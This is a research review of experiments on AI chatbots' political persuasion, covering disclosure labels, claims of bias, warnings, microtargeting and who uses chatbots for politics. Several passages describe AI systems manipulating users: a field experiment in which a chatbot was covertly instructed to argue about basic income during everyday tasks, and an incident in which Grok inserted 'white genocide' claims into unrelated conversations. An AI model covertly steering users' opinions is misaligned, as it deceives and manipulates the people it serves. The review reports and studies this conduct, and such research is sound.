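Earlier studies seem to contradict this, but many of them asked people to rate a message instead of measuring whether it changed their opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when told an AI had written them. People can rate an argument lower because of its author and still be persuaded by it. Labels can also affect other behaviour. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels about how a post was made from labels warning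 that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about how a post was made did little on their own to discourage people from engaging with them.

### An AI that people take for a human

The label trials mostly test whether naming the AI reduces its influence. Boissin and colleagues tested whether an AI gains influence by passing as human. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, they told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Belief fell by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory and by 5 among people who discussed another poorly supported belief. Neither drop depended significantly on whether participants were told they were talking to an AI or an expert.

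Not everyone accepted the cover story. In comments at the end, 45% of those told about an expert clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. People in the expert group also dropped out more often (47.5%, against 42.7% in the AI group). The result stayed the same when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) used a similar design and got a different result. Its 554 British and American participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Compared with a chat about the fire service, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude lowered belief by 7.9 points when participants knew it was an AI and by 13.8 when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants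 who knew it was an AI rated it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

The size of the gap is doubtful because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of everyone given the human label, but did not screen the AI group in the same way. The people who remained may have been unusually trusting. By a rough calculation, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4 if the excluded people had moved as much as the AI group did, and to about 1.4 if the conversation had not moved them at all.

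Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because health is a more personal subject and because people had grown warier of chatbots by the time of the later one. Either could be true. If wariness is growing faster in some groups than in others, concealing that a message comes from an AI might increase its persuasiveness most among the people who would otherwise resist it, but neither experiment compared groups in this way.

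In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of either party and either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue they had chosen. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking to a chatbot from that party that agreed with them, and colder towards their own party after talking to one from their own party that disagreed. Their positions on the issue didn't detectably change, and most of the other effects had gone after a month. The chatbot wasn't optimised to persuade, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a partisan AI could change opinions.

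### Saying that the AI is biased against your party

For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT, a random quarter of participants saw a blank screen, another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to balance them, and the remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Half of this last group also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leaders, and read facts about his political donations and remarks. In all groups, ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of messages.

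| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0 to 4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | None |
| ChatGPT's data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% (plausible range 9 to 35%) |
| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

The general notice about bias made no detectable difference. The strongest claim also made people less likely to change their minds completely. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the published version of the study, reports that among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who had read nothing beforehand abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who had read about Altman.

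The 28% figure is probably a little too low. Nobody in the experiment had a neutral conversation, so part of the 1.20-point fall may be regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the claim would have cut the true effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34%. The 0.34-point difference between the randomly assigned groups is reliable either way.

The warning reduced persuasion slightly more among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), and the experiment was too small to measure it precisely. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no sign that the warning worked better on strong partisans, on people who disliked the other party more, or on people who had trusted AI less to begin with. So there is no good evidence that one kind of person is especially receptive to claims of bias. A claim could still have very uneven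 effects if some groups are more likely to hear it.

Suppose an AI arguing for a rent cap moves supporters of two parties, A and B, by 10 points each, and that a claim of bias cuts the effect by 28% in either party. The effect in each party is then:

**10 × (1 − 0.28 × share of the party that has heard the claim)**

| Share who have heard that the AI is biased against them | Effect in party A | Effect in party B | Gap |
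|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in either party | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Everyone in A, nobody in B | 7.2 | 10.0 | 2.8 |
| Half of A, nobody in B | 8.6 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 60% of A, 40% of B | 8.3 | 8.9 | 0.6 |

In this example, supporters of the two parties are equally persuadable, and the whole gap comes from what they have heard about the AI. A gap of 2.8 points would be difficult to detect, because with a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, a trial would need about 10,000 people for an 80% chance of finding it.

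Differences in exposure could widen the gap, because people who read the strongest claim were also 0.20 SD less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. If the AI reaches half of party B but only 40% of party A, it shifts average opinion by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points in party B and by 0.4 × 7.2 = 2.9 points in party A. Party A's supporters would then keep more of their mistaken beliefs if the AI were correcting errors, but would pick up fewer if it were spreading them.

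The example assumes that a politician's complaint on television has the same effect as a paragraph people must read just before a chat. The complaint may have less effect because people forget it, or more because they hear it repeatedly from someone they like. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a single conversation and asked for opinions immediately afterwards. The 1951 experiment showed that doubts about a source can fade sooner than the effect of its arguments.

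### Warning people that the AI may want to persuade them

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tests a warning about the motives behind a chatbot's answers. Orchinik and Rand told people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

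The warning reduced opinion change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and by about 3.2 in the second, where the result for the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no clear further difference. In the combined results, the general warning alone reduced opinion change by 46%, with a plausible range of 33 to 58%.

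Orchinik and Rand don't compare the warning's effect between parties or age groups. If it halves persuasion for everyone, it will also halve the gap between groups. Suppose that without the warning, people with high trust in AI would move 12 points and people with low trust would move 4. With the warning, they would move 6 and 2, so the gap would fall from 8 points to 4, although the first group would still move three times as far. If only the low-trust group saw the warning, perhaps because only they look for information about AI's risks, the gap would grow to 10 points.

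Warnings don't always reduce influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people getting advice from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and tells them what they want to hear. Labels that described the sycophancy made people see the AI as less objective and less trustworthy, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. One possible reason is that people warned about flattery have to look for flaws in their own position rather than in an opponent's arguments.

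### Why a label fails when a claim of bias works

A label identifies the source but gives no reason to think that the evidence is selective. In the earlier rent-cap example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised an opponent's belief that the cap would lower rents from 20% to 33%. The ratio would be 2 if the opponent expected the source to present such evidence 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. If they then learn that the source favours rent caps, they might raise the 40% to 64%. The ratio would then drop to 1.25, and by Bayes' rule their belief would rise only to 24%. Learning that the source is an AI leaves the 80% and 40% unchanged unless they already think that AIs are biased.

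People talking with a chatbot may also learn nothing new from a label. Even with plain text, 31% of the people whom Gallegos and colleagues told nothing about the author guessed that it was an AI. People may also think AI is less trustworthy than a human in some respects but more expert or impartial in others, and these views could cancel out.

The same reasoning may explain why party leaders' positions didn't weaken arguments. Knowing that a leader opposes a rent cap gives people a reason to oppose it too, but no reason to think the evidence for the cap came from a dishonest source.

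The best test is the British trial with the "AI-generated" banner, because it randomly assigned both the label and a disclosure of intent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* reports that telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. Comparisons across the other trials are weaker evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about bias failed and Orchinik and Rand's general warning succeeded, perhaps because only the warning mentioned a motive. But the first trial concerned mistaken factual beliefs and the second mostly political attitudes, so the subject could also explain the difference.

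In the transcripts, people who read the strongest claim that ChatGPT was biased wrote more and argued more, but they didn't become noticeably more dismissive. Bayes' rule doesn't fully explain this, because people did more than give ChatGPT's evidence less weight. It looks like the counter-arguing that theories of motivated reasoning predict, though the arguing only weakened persuasion and did not reverse it.

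### How people judge campaigns that use chatbots

All of these trials measure opinion after people have talked to an AI or read its message. A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, and may lose goodwill by trying. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot, and whether it offered information or tried to change their mind.

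People in both countries found the chatbot's approach less acceptable than a human's (by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom) and thought worse of the organisation behind it (by 0.55 and 0.48). But they were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human. Willingness was low for both, so it may have had little room to fall, and agreeing to an imagined conversation is easier than having a real one.

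In the United States, people further to the left reacted more strongly to the use of AI, while in the United Kingdom they reacted more strongly to the attempt to persuade. These comparisons are weak evidence of a stable difference between left and right, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had not planned them and people across the political spectrum reacted in broadly the same direction.

In planned comparisons, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that Americans who saw AI as risky were less willing to talk to a chatbot relative to a human. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the chatbot. AI could therefore reach some people whom human campaigners miss. The study measured only reactions to the approach, so its results don't show whether those people would be easier or harder to persuade.

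### Which groups distrust AI

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Age made more difference in Pew's 2023 survey, in which about six in ten Americans aged 65 or older were more concerned than excited, compared with about four in ten under 30. Concern is broader than distrust, since someone can believe what a chatbot says and still worry about AI's effect on jobs.

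The parties differ more clearly on whether AI is politically biased. Among the people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment who read nothing before talking to ChatGPT, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. But most people in this group did not yet have a strong opinion, so politicians could still shape what many of them believe. Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have accused it of reproducing racial and gender bias.

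These findings don't show that Republicans or older people are harder for AI to persuade. Among people who had read no warning, ChatGPT changed the minds of both Democrats and Republicans, even though the two groups differed in how neutral they thought it was. The age difference in concern fits the Polish election trial, where older people changed their views less. To find out whether distrust is the reason, researchers would have to randomly assign both older and younger people to have their trust in AI raised or lowered, and see whether the age gap in persuasion changed.

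## Experiments that tailor messages to groups

A campaign can exploit a difference between groups without knowing what causes it. It can contact only the people who are easiest to persuade, or it can give different people different arguments. Researchers have mostly studied the second approach. In the largest experiment so far, tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each person added less than half a point to an effect of 8.5 points. Telling the chatbot to supply more information increased the effect much more.

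### Choosing whom to contact

Suppose an electorate has two groups of equal size. A campaign's chatbot moves people in the first group 4 points and people in the second 2 points, and the campaign can afford to contact half of all voters. If it picks voters at random, it moves them 3 points on average, which shifts opinion across the electorate by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it contacts only the first group, the shift is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, which is a third more for the same money.

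In practice the campaign has to guess who belongs to which group, and privacy law may stop it from using some of the data that would help. If a is the share of its contacts who really belong to the first group, the shift is:

**0.5 × (4a + 2(1 − a)) = 1 + a**

| Share of contacts in the more persuadable group | Shift in average opinion (points) | Gain over random contact |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 1.5 | None |
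| 60% | 1.6 | 7% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 20% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 33% |

The data also cost money. If they take a tenth of the budget, the campaign can reach only 45% of voters, and it does better than picking at random only if more than two-thirds of its contacts belong to the first group.

The campaign could also be wrong about which group is easier to persuade. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a pilot experiment on 1,000 people would rank the two groups in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The campaign would then contact only the less persuadable group and shift opinion by 1 point, less than random contact would.

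Choosing which voters to contact matters less as contact gets cheaper. A campaign that can afford to reach everyone shifts opinion by 3 points and does not need to choose. Chatbots cost much less than canvassers, so the limit on a campaign's reach may be how many voters are willing to talk to a chatbot.

### Early studies of tailored messages

Tailoring became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. The firm probably exaggerated its success, and later experiments on tailoring gave mixed results.

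In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared messages targeted by demographic and political traits with untargeted strategies. Targeting had an advantage, mainly on some issues. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting by a single trait worked as well as targeting by several. A campaign might therefore benefit from knowing one trait of a voter, but gain no more from a detailed profile.

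*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested messages matched to personality in seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages it had not personalised.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, focused on openness to experience, the degree to which someone prefers the new to the familiar. They used a language model to score how well each of ten real political advertisements from Facebook would suit open people. British participants then rated how persuasive each advertisement was, from 1 to 5, and answered a personality questionnaire. Each standard deviation of mismatch between a participant's openness score and an advertisement's score lowered the rating by 0.07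 points in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second.

They then asked AI models to rewrite advertisements for people with high or low openness. The penalty for a mismatch was 0.03 points when ChatGPT did the rewriting. With the older GPT-3 it was 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

Simchon and colleagues calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates the advertisement above the middle of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person's views change. They cite a review in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, so the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in attitudes or intentions.

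Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on advertisements tailored to personality. The tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings. This is consistent with the finding that warnings about a chatbot's motives cut its effect by almost half but didn't eliminate it.

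*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions directly in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote most of them a message of about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. Some messages used one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Others used incorrect facts, as if the reader were someone else, and a third set used no personal data.

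| Message | Effect compared with no message (points) |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 6.2 |
| Tailored to correct facts | 4.8 |
| Tailored to incorrect facts | 3.1 |

Tailoring gave no clear advantage. On sanctions against China, tailored messages did significantly worse than generic ones (7.3 points against 11.9). Across all four issues, they did 1.4 points worse, but that difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a plausible range for the effect of tailoring, from 3.6 points less persuasive to almost a point more. Additional facts didn't clearly help either.

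Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same arguments may work best for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may get a group's beliefs wrong, or write as if everyone in the group held its most typical view, so that the messages come across as stereotyped.

They also looked for differences by six traits and found one only for age. Tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older more than younger people. Because they tested six traits, that result could easily be due to chance, and in the Polish election trial older people moved less than younger people.

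The experiments on immigration and schooling in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that neither tailoring a message nor turning it into a conversation clearly worked better than one generic message.

### Tailoring in conversations

According to a summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. This result does not isolate the effect of tailoring, because an AI may be more persuasive than people even without personal data. Isolating that effect requires comparing the same AI with and without the data.

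*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three British experiments that made this comparison. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The experiments had 42,357 participants, or 76,977 counting repeat participation.

The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the AI the person's initial rating of the policy and their written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a separate model used the same information to choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn.

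On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an untailored effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the AI made more difference:

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive | 2.29 |
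| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The researchers also tested moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values. Chatbots instructed to use it were less persuasive than chatbots given the basic instruction.

### Counting factual claims

To investigate why the instruction to supply information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They had randomly given the chatbots one of eight instructions, such as telling stories or supplying evidence. For each instruction, they compared the average number of claims with the average opinion afterwards. Persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. At that rate, about one and a half extra claims would match the effect of tailoring.

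Random assignment shows that the instructions caused the differences in both claims and persuasion, but not that the claims caused the persuasion, because a chatbot that tells stories also differs in tone and structure from one that cites evidence. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99 because there were so few instructions to compare.

When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims under the information instruction and 78% under the other instructions. But false claims don't seem to explain its persuasiveness. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

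Chen and colleagues used the same information instruction in two American experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. Its effect depended on the model. These are the results of their second experiment, in percentage points of people who took the chatbot's side:

| Model | Effect with basic instruction | Effect with information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
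| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The models followed the instruction and cited more evidence, but conversations with more explicit evidence were not noticeably more persuasive. With the basic instruction, GPT-5 had often urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, and conversations with more of these appeals tended to change opinions more. The information instruction may have displaced a more effective strategy. This explanation is tentative because Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign these strategies. Still, their results show that the gain of 0.30 points per claim can't be assumed to hold for every model.

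### A chatbot that appeals to people's values

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built around moral reframing, which did badly in the British experiments. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. All participants had already answered questions about how much they valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot was supposed to use these answers to frame its case, for instance by mentioning transgender military veterans to someone who valued loyalty.

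Immediately afterwards, people assigned to the chatbot felt 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0 to 100 scale, depending on the statistical method. A week later, the researchers could no longer reliably distinguish the effect from zero. Even the first result is somewhat uncertain because 12.2% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the other group.

No one talked to an untailored chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much tailoring contributed. In the transcripts, conversations in which the chatbot emphasised both of a person's top two values were associated with about 4.8 points more warmth than conversations in which it emphasised neither. This is only a hint that tailoring helped, because the researchers did not randomly assign how well the chatbot matched each person's values, and people who received a good match may have differed in other ways.

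The chatbot also tailored its arguments less than its instructions suggested. It emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, and it emphasised both of the person's top values in only 36%. In an exploratory analysis, people who cared more about purity, loyalty or authority changed their policy attitudes less. A standard appeal to fairness should suit these people least, so better tailoring might have done the most to persuade them, but they may also be harder to persuade on this subject.

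*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar limitation. All the persuasive texts were personalised, and the control group read neutral texts, so the results can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of persuasion in general.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different things. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages were 4.8 points better than no message and 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones, but 1.4 points worse than generic ones. A campaign can learn whether personal data are worth collecting only from the comparison with generic messages.

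Some of the studies also measured ratings of advertisements instead of opinions.

The type of data may matter too. A person's age or religion is only a rough guide to which argument an AI should use, while their own reasons for a view show which objections it should answer. But the British experiments used people's own reasons and found only a small gain. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations could have much more information to use, but none of these trials tested that.

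A chatbot can adapt during a conversation even if it starts with no personal data. If someone says they oppose a rent cap because it would discourage building, an untailored chatbot can respond to that concern. The 0.43-point gain therefore measures the benefit of having personal data in advance, and the total benefit of adapting to a person could be larger. In the same experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, and some from the extra information in a longer exchange.

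### What small gains say about group differences

Tailoring works only if different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore take the small gain from tailoring as evidence that people don't differ much in how they respond. This is reasonable, but large differences could also produce a small gain.

One possibility is that the AI is bad at choosing the right argument. In this invented example, two groups of equal size respond in opposite ways:

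| | Effect of argument A (points) | Effect of argument B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 6 |

Using either argument for everyone moves opinion 4 points on average, and perfect tailoring would move it 6. If the AI chooses the better argument only 61% of the time, the average is 0.61 × 6 + 0.39 × 2 = 4.4 points. This gain of 0.4 points is about as small as in the British experiments, even though each argument is three times as effective in one group as in the other.

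A generic conversation may also include both arguments already. If a chatbot makes 20 claims, the one that would persuade a particular person may be among them, without any need to predict which one. Tailoring would then add little, even if people responded very differently to individual claims.

Tailoring experiments also provide little evidence about whether some groups are easier to persuade in general. If every argument moves one half of the electorate 12 points and the other half 5, tailoring gains nothing, because the average shift is 8.5 points whichever arguments the two halves receive. But a campaign that can contact only half of all voters would shift average opinion across the electorate by 6 points if it contacted the more persuadable half, compared with 4.25 if it chose voters at random.

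## Evidence from everyday use: who is reached and what they are told

In the trials described so far, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. In everyday use, people decide for themselves what to ask a chatbot, and they seldom ask about politics. When Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot secretly designed to persuade them and let them use it as they liked, opinions moved about a tenth as far as in a single paid conversation. People who initially supported the policy moved further than opponents in the paid conversation, but apparently less far in everyday use.

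### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 xAI's Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Political claims this out of place are easy to notice. Velez and colleagues tested something subtler. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice chat, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent about four weeks getting used to the platform by planning trips, checking facts and doing other small tasks. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

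| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of basic income when an opening arose | About autumn |
| Open | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the person's view of basic income |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |

Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject. The covert instructions allowed the chatbot to include a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation.

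Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic questions to everyone's platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

By the end, the covert chatbot had moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side it argued, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. The open conversation moved opinion 0.36 SD. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

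The effect wasn't small simply because the chatbot was bad at arguing. In a separate trial with 1,000 people, the two AI models behind the platform shifted views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD in direct conversations. Secrecy doesn't explain the small effect either. In an earlier test on the platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media as good for mental health. They became 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than people who received balanced answers. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and indistinguishable from zero after nine.

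The covert group was also 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else during the experiment, but they were earning money for it, and an ordinary company's customers could leave.

### Why exposure times effect gives the wrong answer

Researchers who use the exposure formula can usually enter only the effect from a paid conversation. Here they also have the true answer to compare that effect with.

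| | Prior opponents | Prior supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Share who encountered the subject | 65% | 56% |
| Effect of one open conversation (SD) | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Predicted covert effect (SD) | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Measured covert effect (SD) | 0.057 | 0.022 |

(The exposure figures include a few people who began neutral and whom the researchers randomly assigned to hear one side.)

The predictions are much too high, and they put the wrong group first. Velez and colleagues do not give standard errors for the separate groups, but group sizes allow a rough estimate. The difference of 0.20 SD in the open conversation is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The covert difference of 0.035 SD is less than one standard error, so it is unclear whether opponents really moved further in everyday use. It is fairly clear, however, that supporters were easier to move in an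 open conversation about this policy and that their lead did not carry over to everyday use.

The formula fails because the effect on exposed people depends on the kind of exposure. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one, and its covert arguments against the policy were fewer and more hedged than those for it. Participants answered questions minutes after the open conversation, but often weeks after the last covert remark.

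Three factors could roughly account for the tenfold shortfall. Only about half of the covert group heard the intended argument, which alone would cut the effect from 0.36 to about 0.18 SD. Among those who heard it, the effect was 0.068 SD overall, but about 0.14 SD for people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey. If that difference is due to fading, fading halved the effect again, and the weakness of a passing remark accounts for the remaining factor of about two and a half. But people with recent openings may differ from others in many ways, and the estimate for them is imprecise.

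Adding more persuasive remarks would not increase the effect either. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many opportunities each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

### What a field experiment can and can't measure

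A field experiment can show how often a chance to make an argument comes up, whether people notice the argument, and how much of its effect lasts until they are surveyed. A survey experiment doesn't measure these things, because researchers arrange the conversation and question participants immediately afterwards.

It is hard to tell from field data which groups are easiest to persuade, because groups also differ in how often they hear an argument and in what form. The small average effect also makes differences between groups hard to detect. In a comparison between two equal halves of the sample, the covert experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.10 SD, three times the average effect. The gap between people who trusted the platform and people who didn't was only about 0.04 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned to compare 17 subgroups, and found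 larger effects among the heaviest early users of the platform and among people who had used AI moderately before the study, but they could not distinguish most differences from chance.

A field experiment can also have an unusual sample. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited to this one enrolled.

| Share of | All registered voters in the three states | People in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
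| Democrats | 39% | 52% |
| Republicans | 31% | 16% |
| People aged 65 or over | 29% | 20% |
| People who voted in 2022 | 48% | 61% |

The experiment included only about 500 Republicans, so it offers little evidence about them. It also tested just one policy. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues that divide the parties, although a company might produce larger effects by training its model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph of instructions.

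### Who uses chatbots for politics

The best recent figures on exposure come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. About half of Americans used chatbots in February 2026. Use differed most by age. Among people under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 or over. Roughly three-quarters of people 65 or over never used a chatbot.

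This age gap could matter more than any known difference in persuadability. If every ChatGPT user heard the same argument and moved 10 points, average opinion would shift 5.7 points among people under 50 and 2.8 among older people. If older users moved only 6 points, as in the rent-cap example, the average shift among older people would fall to 1.7 points, less than a third of the shift among younger people.

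In a May survey by the polling firm Change Research, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to do so. A much larger share were likely to see AI-written election information in Google's search results without looking for it.

Republicans may be less likely than Democrats to accept an offer to use AI, but the evidence is weak. Republicans made up 26% of the voters whom Velez and colleagues invited but 18% of those who started the first survey, while the Democratic share rose from 43% to 49%. The universities running the study, rather than the chatbot, may have put off some Republicans.

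### Why estimates run from 8% to 40%

Estimates of how many Americans have used AI for election information vary widely. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton University researchers, cites 8% from Pew and 40% from two American civic organisations, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. Even Pew's own figures cover a wide range, depending on what counts as use:

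| Use of AI | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Reading AI summaries above search results | About 60% |
| Using chatbots at all | About half |
| Using chatbots to search for information | About four in ten |
| Using chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Using AI for election information | 8% |

Someone who searches for a candidate and reads the AI summary might answer yes to a question about "AI" but no to one about "chatbots". Someone who asks ChatGPT how tariffs work might or might not count that as election information.

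Differences in timing and recruitment also matter. Pew conducted its survey nearly nine months before the November election, when few people had begun to study their ballots. It recruits participants by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and interviews some of them by telephone. Change Research used online advertisements and text messages, which are more likely to reach people who spend a lot of time online. The headline figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes, so neither 8% nor 40% is a safe number to put into the exposure formula.

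### What people ask

Company records don't rely on people's memories, but they count conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, and elections or voting in 0.51%. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

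These small percentages are compatible with the surveys. A person who has 200 conversations with AI in a year, one of them about an election, counts in a survey as a user of AI for election information. In the company's records, that one conversation is only 0.5% of the person's conversations.

Political use also rises sharply near a vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections or voting came up in more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as a candidate's position on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help choosing when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure.

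This complicates the expectation that chatbots will mostly reach politically engaged people with firm opinions, because an engaged voter may have no opinion about a local judge. In the Massachusetts trial, arguments about a little-discussed ballot measure shifted people's views much more than arguments about Trump and Harris did in the national trial. If people mainly consult chatbots about little-discussed contests, exposure will be highest where persuasion is easiest, and a paid trial about a presidential race could understate the effect.

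Claude's users are not typical, since 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and at most about 10% use Claude. Anthropic's records show what Claude's users ask, but not which users are Republicans or over 65, or whether their opinions changed.

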